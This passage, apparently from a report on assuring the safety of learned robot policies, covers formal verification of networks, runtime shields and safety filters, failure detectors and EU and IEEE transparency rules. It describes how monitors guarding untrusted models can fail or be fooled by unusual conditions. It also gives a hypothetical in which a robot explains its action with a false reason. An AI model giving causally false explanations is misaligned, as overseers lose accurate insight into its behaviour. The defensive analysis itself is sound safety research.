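Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this usually makes it less accurate. One image classifier in the 2026 competition labeled 83.5% of test images correctly, and its designers could prove that 66.0% would keep the correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A version trained for changes of up to 8 levels labeled 57.2% correctly, and they could prove that 35.5% would keep the correct label under changes of that size.

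Most of the image properties are equally modest. One benchmark for indoor robots checks whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 cases. A household robot's camera moves half a metre in normal use, about 50,000 times as far.

The tools can also be wrong. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, far more than the winner did. But 19 of those proofs conflicted with counterexamples once the organisers allowed for rounding errors of up to a millionth. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, but that benchmark contains almost no cases with known counterexamples, so it could hardly have exposed a mistake. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

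An assessor should therefore ask for a second tool to confirm the result, or for a proof that a simple program can check. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require checkable proofs eventually. Building a second tool has become easier. Two researchers used the AI system Claude Code to write Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 main-track cases without a wrong answer.

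### When each action changes the next input

The speed limit in the example applies to one action at a time. A collision usually follows a series of actions, each of which changes the distance in the network's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop, and proving anything about it requires both the network and a model of how the robot moves.

Suppose the robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still, and the network updates the robot's speed every quarter of a second. If the distance between them is d at one update, it is d − 0.25 × speed at the next. The robot starts between 1.0 and 1.2 metres away, and the developer wants to prove that it never comes closer than 0.5 metres.

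One approach is to calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in after a given number of steps. The table compares the true set with the one that interval arithmetic computes from the exact range of speeds at each step.

| Step | True distances (m) | Distances from interval arithmetic (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
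| 2 | 0.625 to 0.70 | 0.475 to 0.85 |

After two steps the calculated set extends below 0.5 metres, so the proof fails, although the robot actually stays at least 0.625 metres away. The calculation pairs the shortest distance with the highest speed, even though the robot is slowest when it is closest. Each step also starts from the previous overestimate and adds to it. Tools such as NNV and CORA reduce this problem by using shapes that represent how quantities vary together. Even so, a reachable set calculated step by step normally covers only a fixed number of steps.

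A barrier certificate can prove that a robot is safe for all future steps at once. It is a function B of the robot's state that meets three conditions: B is zero or more in every starting state, B is negative in every forbidden state, and if B is zero or more before a step, it is also zero or more after the step. If such a function exists, the robot can never reach a forbidden state.

Here, B = d − 0.5 works. Between 0.5 and 1 metre the speed is 2d − 1, so the new value of B is

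d − 0.25(2d − 1) − 0.5 = 0.5(d − 0.5)

Each step halves B, which never becomes negative. From 1 to 1.2 metres the speed equals d, so the new distance is 0.75d, which is at least 0.75 metres. The property therefore holds however long the robot runs. (Engineers also use such functions during operation, to filter a robot's actions.)

The result depends on the model of the robot's motion. If the network updated the robot's speed only every 0.75 seconds, a robot 1 metre from a person would travel 0.75 metres before the next update and stop 0.25 metres away, even though the proof of the speed limit would still be correct. The certificate also assumes that the person stands still, but someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.4 metres in 0.25 seconds.

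For more complicated systems, researchers train a second network as the certificate and then verify it. One VNN-COMP benchmark merges the certificate, the policy and the motion model into a single network so that an ordinary verification tool can check the certificate's conditions. The winner settled all 12 cases in both years, proving six and refuting six. These systems have two to six state variables.

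Another benchmark uses certificates to show that a simulated drone with six state variables settles into stable flight. The winner solved all 80 cases, but the motion model was a small network trained to approximate the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to that approximation. A model of a seven-jointed arm needs 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and more to include the wheeled base, the glass the arm is holding or the toddler.

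### Why VLAs are out of reach

Most recent VLAs have roughly 40,000 to 100,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers that the best tool could only partly verify. Many also produce an action by refining random noise in several passes, so a proof would have to cover every pass and every possible value of the noise. Better algorithms and hardware may narrow this gap, but the change in the vision-transformer results from 2025 to 2026 shows no sign of this.

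The other obstacle is defining the inputs formally. A range of distances, such as 0.4 to 1.2 metres, is a precisely defined set. But to prove that a VLA always slows down when a person is in view, a developer would need a formula that separates images containing a person from all other images. Nobody has such a formula, and even an infinitely fast verification tool could not complete the proof without one.

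Most proofs about images avoid this problem by starting from a single photograph labelled by hand and showing that small changes to its pixels do not alter the network's answer. Such a proof can rule out some strange failures, but a proof about a photograph of a person does not cover the same person seen from the other side of the room.

Developers can also use a second network to define the set of images a proof covers. In a VNN-COMP benchmark, a trained generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a camera image of a vehicle ahead. The verification tool has to prove that another network's estimate of the distance stays close to the true one. Having only five inputs makes the problem manageable even for large networks, and in 2026 the best tools solved 20 of 21 cases. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so if the generator never produces a person half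 hidden by a fridge door, the proof doesn't cover that scene. The approach is therefore more useful for a runway or a motorway than for a kitchen.

### A small verified network behind a large model

Proofs work for small networks with simple inputs, so a designer can have such a network choose the robot's actions. Corsi, Kim and Fox built FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning) this way. A large "controller" receives the camera images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a "safety module" with two layers of 32 neurons. The module also receives readings from simple sensors and chooses the action.

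The proof depends on the limits on those numbers. They let the tool check the module against every list the controller could send, so the result holds even if the controller has completely misread the scene.

The rules concern only the simple sensors. The indoor robot has 11 distance readings spread across the 180 degrees in front of it. Under one of its five rules, it must not turn left or drive forward if the three leftmost readings are 0.2 metres or less. For a four-legged robot outdoors, ten rules forbid steps towards an edge of the work area that is less than 2 metres away. An on-screen test arena has four similar rules.

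Before deployment, a tool called ε-ProVe divides the module's possible inputs into a certified part, where the module follows the rules, and an uncertified part. When the robot's inputs fall in the uncertified part, a "shield" checks the chosen action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

| Task | Inputs certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Runs with a violation, without shield | Actions replaced |
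|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen arena | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, VLA controller | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

With the shield on, none of the simulated robots broke a rule. Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes and is needed only once per module.

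Corsi and colleagues describe the disruption from the shield as low, which is fair for three of the four rows. In the VLA version, the shield prevented violations in 2.7% of runs, but success fell by 11.9 percentage points. One likely reason is that a safe replacement action does not necessarily move the robot towards the goal. A run can last 500 steps, so replacing 1.13% of actions can mean five or six unplanned moves, and the robot may run out of time.

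The certified percentages may also overstate how much the tool proved. Outdoors, the ten rules forbid something in only a quarter of all combinations of position and heading. If the 82.7% refers to the whole input space, as the description suggests, up to 75 percentage points of it needed no proof, and the tool may have certified as little as 31% of the inputs for which a rule applies.

Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of the indoor system on a real wheeled robot, in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. Over 18 episodes with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, its success rate was the same, but it collided in 27.8% of episodes. This is encouraging, particularly because they had not retrained the system for the real robot. But 18 episodes without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

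### What the FEARL certificate covers

FEARL's certificate is statistical, unlike the speed-limit proof, which left no exceptions. ε-ProVe samples points in each region of inputs and accepts, rejects or splits the region according to the results. In the simulated tasks, the target was 99.99% confidence that the module breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified volume. The certificate for the real robot used far fewer samples and had a lower confidence of 97.6%. The shield does not check actions in the certified regions, so it would miss any violations there.

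A share of the input space is also different from a share of the robot's time. Corsi and colleagues prove that the violation rate is at most 0.005 × D × V, where V is the certified share of the input space and D measures how concentrated the robot's time is in parts of that space, with D = 1 if it encounters all inputs equally often. With V = 0.789 and D = 50, the limit is about 20% of steps. The custom indoor module has 23 input variables. If each stayed within half of its range, D would be at least 2²³, or about 8 million, and the limit would be far above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

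For rules this simple, the shield could instead check every action. This would remove the statistical gap and take almost no computing time, because each check only compares 11 readings with a threshold. Certification makes more sense when the runtime check is slow or when a developer wants to know in advance how much a policy will depend on its shield.

Both the certificate and the shield depend on accurate sensor readings. If the real robot's laser scanner gets no valid return in some direction, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres, so a glass door that returns no signal would register as open space. The 11 readings are 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 centimetres at a distance of 0.2 metres, wide enough for a chair leg to go undetected. The software also averages up to five scans, taken ten times a second. If a foot appeared 0.1 metres away in front of a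 distant wall, the average could take nearly half a second to fall below the threshold.

The rules apply to single actions, so proving that a policy follows them does not prove that the robot avoids collisions in closed loop. In simulation, the indoor robot chooses an action every quarter of a second, and a walking person covers twice the 0.2-metre threshold in that time. The rules can also conflict. When obstacles are close on both sides, they forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, which are the indoor robot's only actions.

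The certificate also does not cover hazards that depend on what objects are. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table. All their tasks involve moving to a location by choosing among three or four actions, whereas a VLA clearing a table controls an arm continuously.

FEARL's most useful feature for a household robot manufacturer may be that its certificate would remain valid after the monthly retraining of the large model, as long as the safety module's weights stayed frozen. This is because the certificate does not depend on what the controller sends. Corsi and colleagues trained the two parts of their VLA version together and did not test this. The manufacturer would still have to measure how often the shield intervened with the new model, and whether the robot could still do its job.

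## Guarding the policy while it runs

FEARL's shield replaces a forbidden action just before the robot carries it out. Engineers used this method long before robots ran on large models. An untrusted controller proposes each action, a simpler trusted component checks it, and a fallback takes over if the action fails the check. The safety argument then depends on the checker and the fallback, so the policy can be opaque. The design works well when the hazard can be measured as a distance or a speed. It is less reliable when the checker is a learned model or when the robot has no safe fallback.

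### A trusted fallback behind an untrusted policy

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could try new control software on running equipment. An advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simple one that performs less well but is easy enough to verify serves as a backup. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before it reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover.

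In the kitchen, the VLA would be the advanced controller. The simple controller might brake the wheels and hold the gripper level. The decision module would check many times a second whether braking now would still leave the robot clear of the nearest person.

Aviation has a standard for the same idea, ASTM F3269, which ASTM International first published in 2017 for drones and later extended to other aircraft. It describes how to surround a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, which for a drone might be landing or opening a parachute. The developer concentrates the assurance effort on the monitor, switch and recovery functions.

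Tsai and colleagues point out that such designs assume the policy cannot bypass the safety mechanism and the robot will still have enough information, time and control to act safely when the mechanism intervenes. A manufacturer can ensure the first through the wiring and software, but the second depends on what is happening in the kitchen.

### How fast a safety margin may shrink

Switching controllers interrupts the task, so many runtime safety filters instead change the proposed action as little as possible. One common type uses a control barrier function, which plays the same role as the barrier certificate in the earlier proof but works during operation. The engineer defines a safety margin h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

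rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but no faster than α times its current size.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.4 metres from a person, so h is the distance minus 0.4. At a distance of 1.0 metre, h is 0.6. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second. If the VLA commands 0.9, the filter reduces it to 0.6, but it leaves a command of 0.5 unchanged. The limit falls to 0.3 metres per second at 0.7 metres and to zero at 0.4 metres. A robot that starts at 1.0 metre and always approaches at the limit would be 0.62 metres away after one second and 0.48 after two, and would never reach 0.4.

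The condition limits how fast the gap closes, regardless of who is moving. If the person is a metre away and walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot has to back away at 1.0 metre per second. A robot with its back to the fridge cannot do that, so no action satisfies the condition.

The choice of α also matters because it affects how hard the robot must brake. With α = 5 per second, the limit at 1.0 metre rises to 3 metres per second, and following the shrinking limit from there would require braking at 15 metres per second squared, which is harder than ordinary wheels can manage without slipping. The formula would still give a speed limit, but the robot could not slow down fast enough to stay within it. An engineer therefore has to choose h and α to suit what the motors and brakes can do.

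### States from which it is already too late

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates which states the robot can still recover from. For every state, it finds the lowest margin to the safety limit that the robot would reach using its best control against the worst disturbance in the model. If that margin is negative, some disturbance will make the robot break the limit whatever it does, even if it is well clear of the limit now.

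Suppose the robot can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, and the person stands still. From 1 metre per second, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. If it starts braking 1.0 metre from the person, it stops 0.5 metres away, which is 0.1 metres more than the 0.4-metre limit requires. If it starts at 0.8 metres, it stops 0.3 metres away and breaks the limit, even though it had a margin of 0.4 metres when it began braking. A reachability filter leaves the policy alone while the calculated value is positive and applies the best evasive action as the value approaches zero.

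The usual calculation divides the range of each state variable into points on a grid. With 100 points per variable, distance and speed give 10,000 states. The 14 variables of a seven-jointed arm give 10²⁸, which no computer can handle. Researchers can train a neural network to approximate the values instead, but the result is no longer a proof.

Both methods also need a formula for the margin, and nobody has one for how close a vase is to toppling. A latent safety filter, which Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced in 2025, learns the margin from images. A world model condenses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. People label images of failures, such as a toppled vase or spilled drink, and a classifier learns to recognise the corresponding latent states. The system then runs an approximate reachability calculation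 on the latent states so that the filter can intervene before the vase topples.

The filter extends runtime protection to hazards that distance sensors cannot measure. However, it covers only the kinds of failure that someone has labelled, and, like other world models, it is likely to be weak at predicting accidents.

### Detecting failure from the policy's own signals

A robot can also fail without coming near any limit. For example, it may close its gripper beside a glass and carry on with nothing in its hand. *SAFE* (2025), by Gu, Ju and colleagues, describes a detector for such failures. A small network takes as input the numbers in the VLA's final layer, which the VLA then turns into a movement, and scores how likely the run is to fail. This takes less than a millisecond per step.

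The detector learns from whole runs labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. For the real-robot test, Gu and colleagues recorded 780 runs on one arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as putting a knife on a plate or unfolding a cloth. They kept three randomly chosen tasks out of training and repeated the test with five different selections of tasks.

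The results use ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows results for the simpler of two versions of the detector.

| Policy and setting | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| π0, simulated | 73.5% | 73.3% |
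| Reproduction of π0, simulated | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8% | 64.2% |

The last figure is the most relevant to a household robot, which will often receive requests that its developer never tested. At 64.2%, the detector is better than guessing but would miss many failures or raise many false alarms. The best alternative scored 60.3%, and methods based on the policy's confidence in its own output scored between 46% and 54%, about the same as guessing. Gu and colleagues suggest that failures on the varied real tasks had too little in common for the detector to learn a general pattern.

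In simulation, failed runs always lasted until the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would have looked perfect. Gu and colleagues removed this clue by scoring all runs of a task at the same point in time. In one simulated test, the detector still flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. A warning that early would let the robot ask for help before it had picked anything up.

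### What conformal prediction guarantees

A detector needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction uses past examples to set the threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Suppose the developer records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 90th lowest of these scores. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the false alarm rate is at most 10%. *SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold changes during the run.

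The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the detector works, but it covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random scores would satisfy it and catch just 10% of failures. A 1% limit on false alarms requires at least 99 successful runs, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999.

More seriously, the new run has to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Suppose the developer recorded runs in a bright kitchen, but the customer's kitchen is dim. If dim light raises the scores of successful runs, far more than 10% of those runs could trigger an alarm. If it lowers the scores, the detector will miss more failures. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to unseen ones, the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen rate in three of five tests.

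Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to reduce this problem by training the detector and setting its threshold on data that also included runs with extra objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded requests. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over nine threshold settings.

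| Policy on a real arm | *SAFE* | *SAFECAST* | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The extra data helped both policies. But for π0, a detector that raised an alarm on every run would have scored higher than either method, because about 58% of the runs failed. The original threshold for π0 also came from only 14 successful runs, too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below about 7%. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the guarantee when conditions change. How much the method helps depends on how well the developer has anticipated the changes, which is hard to do for 100,000 homes.

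### Correcting the action

After an alarm, the robot still needs a way to choose its next action. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) describe a filter that also adjusts the policy's action. At each moment, it scores whether the camera can see the target object, whether the scene resembles the policy's training demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A small network weights the three scores by task stage, because the gripper inevitably hides the object during a grasp.

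A second network, Q, predicts the lowest combined score that the robot will reach during the rest of the run. If Q is negative, the filter changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative or it has taken ten steps. The filter is similar to a reachability filter, but it learns from successful and failed runs, without a model of the robot's dynamics.

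Learning Q requires many failures, which Ahmed and Begum produced in a simulated copy of the scene. Building the copy from 100 photographs took about 20 minutes. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task while moving objects and disturbing its actions, and about 40% of the runs failed.

They then tested a policy on a real arm with two tasks, picking up a sweet and placing an object in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 20–25% of trials without the filter and in all 50 trials of each task with it. The figures without the filter must contain an error, since 25.0% of 50 trials would be 12.5 successes, but that error can't explain such a large improvement. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate with the filter could still be as high as 6% on each task.

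The result applies to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their demonstrated positions. Q becomes unreliable further away. Ahmed and Begum describe their assurance as empirical, with no formal guarantee. That range is probably enough for a fixed workstation, but objects on a kitchen table would move beyond it during most meals.

In one comparison, Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of the policy and used disagreement between them as a warning sign. The method scored 52.5% on ROC-AUC, barely better than guessing, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. Training several copies of a policy therefore may not give a monitor an independent check.

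### When stopping is the hazard

Many designs fall back on stopping the robot. A humanoid robot falls over if its power is cut, possibly onto someone, so an emergency stop has to keep the motors running and bring the robot to a stable stance. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a stop works, and calls a state "safe-stoppable" if a fixed stopping routine can bring the robot to its standing pose without a fall or collision.

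Their robot, a Unitree G1, picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They recorded its states during the task and ran the stopping routine from those states in simulation. In many of the unsafe stops, the robot kept its balance and its legs stayed still, but its arms hit something as they returned to the standing pose. They then trained a network to predict from the robot's current state whether a stop would succeed, so that it could trigger the stop before a safe one became impossible.

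The table shows how the choice of threshold affected the predictions in simulation.

| Threshold | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 98.9% |

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unstoppable states meets SIL 2, a reliability grade in functional-safety standards that roughly corresponds to PL d. This seems too generous, because the grade applies to a complete safety function, including its hardware and how engineers developed it, and the monitor setting that achieves this rate would also raise a false alarm in 38% of stoppable states. Tested on five runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unstoppable states and 70.0% of stoppable ones. When the simulated floor had more grip than usual, the share of unstoppable states the monitor recognised fell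 from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tended to trip during the stop.

An arm fixed to a table cannot fall, but stopping it abruptly can spill what it is holding. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment by Hynninen and Kyrki in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the motion of the liquid into account, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. For an arm braking steadily from half a metre per second, the gentler stop would add about 3.5 centimetres of travel. That extra distance is worth accepting to avoid spilling hot liquid on someone, but the filter has to allow for it in advance.

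Tsai and colleagues treat having no workable recovery left as a separate way for a household robot to fail, alongside misreading the scene and forgetting earlier events. The robot may notice the danger too late, or its fallback may not suit its load and surroundings. They imagine two deliveries that differ only in whether the robot's container is empty or full of water. In both, someone steps into the robot's path. The robot's usual stop is safe when the container is empty but throws water at the person when it is full. A gentler stop would avoid both the collision and the spill, but only if it began earlier.

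The proposed test uses water and a padded moving obstacle. Testers would first vary the load, the floor's grip, the clearance and the timing to find out when a safe recovery is still possible. They would then let the robot decide when to act and compare its decision with those results. A delivery that the robot abandons without harming anyone would count as safe. Few of the benchmarks described earlier measure whether a robot can abandon a task safely, although a household robot will probably have to do so often.

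### What false alarms cost

A threshold that catches more failures also interrupts more successful runs. Suppose a household robot performs 20 tasks a day and fails at 2% of them, and its detector catches 90% of failures but raises a false alarm on 10% of successful tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, the detector catches 18 of the 20 failures and raises 98 false alarms. About 84% of its alarms are therefore false, and the household gets roughly two false alarms a day. People are likely to start dismissing the alarms without looking, or to ask how to turn the detector off.

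How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the robot responds. *TAIL-Safe* wrongly flagged 1.58% of safe states, or roughly one in a typical run of 78 steps. This did little harm because the filter only adjusted the action. If each false alarm had stopped the robot and summoned a person, the robot would have been nearly useless. A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if it triggers a minor response, such as slowing down or taking another look.

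Several checks together can be stricter than anyone intended. If two independent checks each wrongly block 5% of safe tasks, together they block nearly 10%. Kim and colleagues, who argue for modular guardrails, give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its gripper. They suggest increasing the required clearance instead, for example from 0.3 to 1.0 metres, and letting the robot take a slower route to a place further from the child.

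A barrier filter can do this by changing one number. With the child 1.5 metres away and α = 1 per second, the highest approach speed would fall from 1.2 to 0.5 metres per second. The robot could then put the pan down, if another component had recognised that the pan was hot.

### A separate guard or a safer policy

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim et al.) proposes two separate checks. A "decision gate" reviews the plan before the robot moves and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. Every motor command must then pass through an "action gate," which checks it and can change or block it. Each gate can be tested and updated without retraining the policy.

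The alternative is to train the policy to behave safely. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behaviour, but argue that it leaves nothing to stop the robot when the policy makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation. Training data also contain very few serious accidents. These are good reasons to want a separate check, although the paper is a position statement and does not compare the two approaches experimentally.

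Evidence for the alternative is also limited. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey by a different group, Kim and colleagues, distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and experimental evidence, and finds little evidence of any kind for methods that build safety into how a policy generates actions. It also calls interventions triggered by a model's uncertainty immature, which is consistent with *SAFE*'s results on unseen tasks.

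A guard is often not fully independent of the policy. A decision gate that can assess situations involving hot pans and children is probably a large model trained on much of the same data as the policy, and the guardrails paper acknowledges that the two may make the same mistakes. The decision gate may also be too slow, so the action gate would have to restrict the robot's movements until the decision gate returned a result.

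The detector in *SAFE* is even less separate from the policy, because it reads the policy's internal activations. Retraining the policy changes what those activations mean. A manufacturer that updates its policy every month would have to check the detector each time, and probably record new runs to retrain it and reset its threshold. A filter that measures distance would not need retraining when the policy changes.

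For hazards that sensors can detect directly by measuring distance, speed or force, a separate filter should be the main protection, because it works no matter how badly the policy behaves. Training the policy to be cautious is still worthwhile, because a policy that slows down near people on its own will trigger the filter less often. Fewer interventions matter because they can make a robot much less likely to finish its task, as FEARL's VLA version showed. The manufacturer should make the filter as reliable as it would for a policy without this training, because an update could remove the learned caution without anyone noticing.

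The pill box needs a different approach, because an action gate cannot detect a misplaced pill. The household would have to rely on the policy's training and perhaps on a second model that checks the label, and neither guarantees that the pills are in the right place. For a task like this, having a person check the box before anyone takes the pills is probably cheaper and more reliable than any filter now available.

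## Who is owed an explanation of a robot's behaviour

Checking the pill box shows a person where the robot put the pills, but not why. Whether someone needs to know why depends on what they have to decide. Someone standing next to the robot has to predict its next move, an accident investigator has to reconstruct what it did, and an assessor has to judge how it will behave in untested situations. European law mostly requires announcements, records and instructions, which a manufacturer can provide without knowing how the policy computes its actions. The assessor's need is harder to meet, and researchers disagree about whether meeting it requires a policy that people can understand.

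### What each person needs

Suppose the kitchen robot is about to carry the bread knife to the sink. A visitor at the table needs to know where the arm is going early enough to keep out of its way. Saying "Taking the knife to the sink" takes about two seconds, in which a robot moving at half a metre per second covers a metre, so it has to speak before it moves. A developer can test the announcement by counting how often the robot does what it announced and how often visitors who hear it can point to where the arm will go. A toddler will not understand the words, so the robot has to keep its distance from the child instead.

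The manufacturer can also enforce the announced route with a conventional controller that stops the arm if it strays. The visitor can then rely on the announcement even though nobody understands the policy.

Now suppose the robot leaves the knife on a low shelf and a child is cut. An investigator needs the camera images, the request, the motor commands and their times, and the exact version of the weights. The log should also include the random noise from which many VLAs generate actions. The investigator can then run the same policy on the recorded images, check that it repeats the mistake, and change one thing at a time, all without interpreting the network's internals. If the policy takes the knife to the sink after the investigator edits out a napkin that hid the blade, the napkin was probably a cause.

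Such a log raises a privacy problem because it is a video record of a family's kitchen. Two camera streams, each compressed to 2 megabits per second, together take up about 1.8 gigabytes an hour, or 50 gigabytes a week at four hours a day, which costs little to store. The robot can't save just the moments around an incident, as a car's recorder can with a crash, because a misplaced pill triggers nothing and the household may not notice it for days. Compression also alters the images slightly, so a replay may not reproduce the original action.

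Announcements and logs are less useful to the assessor because they describe particular actions. In the earlier pill-box example, an assessor can test whether the robot recognises medicines or just avoids blue by showing it a white pill box and a blue sweet tin, again without reading the network. But only someone who already suspects the colour would think of that test, and the policy might be responding to the lid, the kettle next to the box, or a pattern no person would notice. The assessor therefore needs either a limit that holds whatever the policy does or a good reason to expect the same behaviour in new cases.

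### What European law requires

Section 1.1.6 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation includes a requirement for machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. "Where relevant", designers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators "in a comprehensible manner", such as "what it is going to do and why". Whether a frozen VLA counts as such a machine is still disputed.

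This duty is one of several ergonomic principles that designers must take into account to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. The annex defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A grandparent who asks the robot to clear the table is presumably operating it, but a visitor or toddler nearby is only an "exposed person", someone in a danger zone. Another section can require a warning signal before a machine starts, with time for exposed persons to get away, but it does not entitle them to be told what the machine plans to do.

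A requirement to explain "why" is also easy to meet. "Because you asked me to clear the table" is a true and comprehensible reason, but it doesn't explain how the policy chose the robot's movements. A robot that reads out the request and its next step would probably comply.

Section 1.2.1 requires the control system of the same class of machine to allow recording of data on "the safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems. The data must remain available for one year after collection. For the kitchen robot, this would cover what the hand detector registered and when it triggered a stop. It probably would not cover the VLA's choice of a low shelf for the knife, because clearing a table is not a safety function.

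The records serve "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the clause gives an injured child's family no right to see them. A related clause requires a log of safety-software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. Eighteen months after an accident, an authority might therefore be able to find out which version was running but not what the software had detected.

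The family may have a better route through liability law. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that the new directive covers software and AI, and that enforcement must begin by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer could therefore lose a case it would have won with a good log, which is a stronger incentive to keep one than the one-year rule.

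The AI Act's transparency duty for high-risk systems instead benefits deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, these systems must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A care company that puts robots in its clients' homes is a deployer, unlike a family that buys one.

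The provider must supply instructions that state the system's tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it or create risks. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people, which might include toddlers in the case of a hand detector. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". On a natural reading, this requires nothing of a manufacturer whose robot lacks that ability.

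Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, Article 13 will not apply directly to robots that count as machinery, but the Commission could extend the duty to households when it adds matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The voluntary standard IEEE 7001, which the IEEE Standards Association (2022) lists as active, is more demanding at its higher levels. It sets separate levels of transparency for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft levels for robots, summarised here for two of these groups.

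| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visualisation of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
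| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

A manufacturer can reach level 2 for users and level 3 for investigators with good documentation and recording. Giving reasons is harder because the draft defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of an action. If the robot said it had left the pill box alone "because it contains medicine" when it was really avoiding blue objects, the answer would not meet this definition. The manufacturer therefore needs a way to check what caused the action, which the Machinery Regulation does not explicitly require.

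The need for reasons is clearest after an accident. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Investigators can partly answer that question by replaying a policy with altered images, but only for causes they think to test.

Certifiers can ask for source code, details of the training data and everything needed to repeat the manufacturer's tests. But Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a neural network counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand its behaviour. They also cite evidence that explanations can make people overconfident in a model.

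A claim of compliance alone means little, because a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a user manual could be enough for that. The intended use should determine the level. In one worked example, a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner needs only level 3 for investigators because it has few behaviours and does not learn. The case for level 4 is much stronger for a table-clearing robot with a learned policy. In 2021 there was no standard log format for robots in general, but *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) mentions a draft specification for an "Ethical Black Box", a recorder for social robots.

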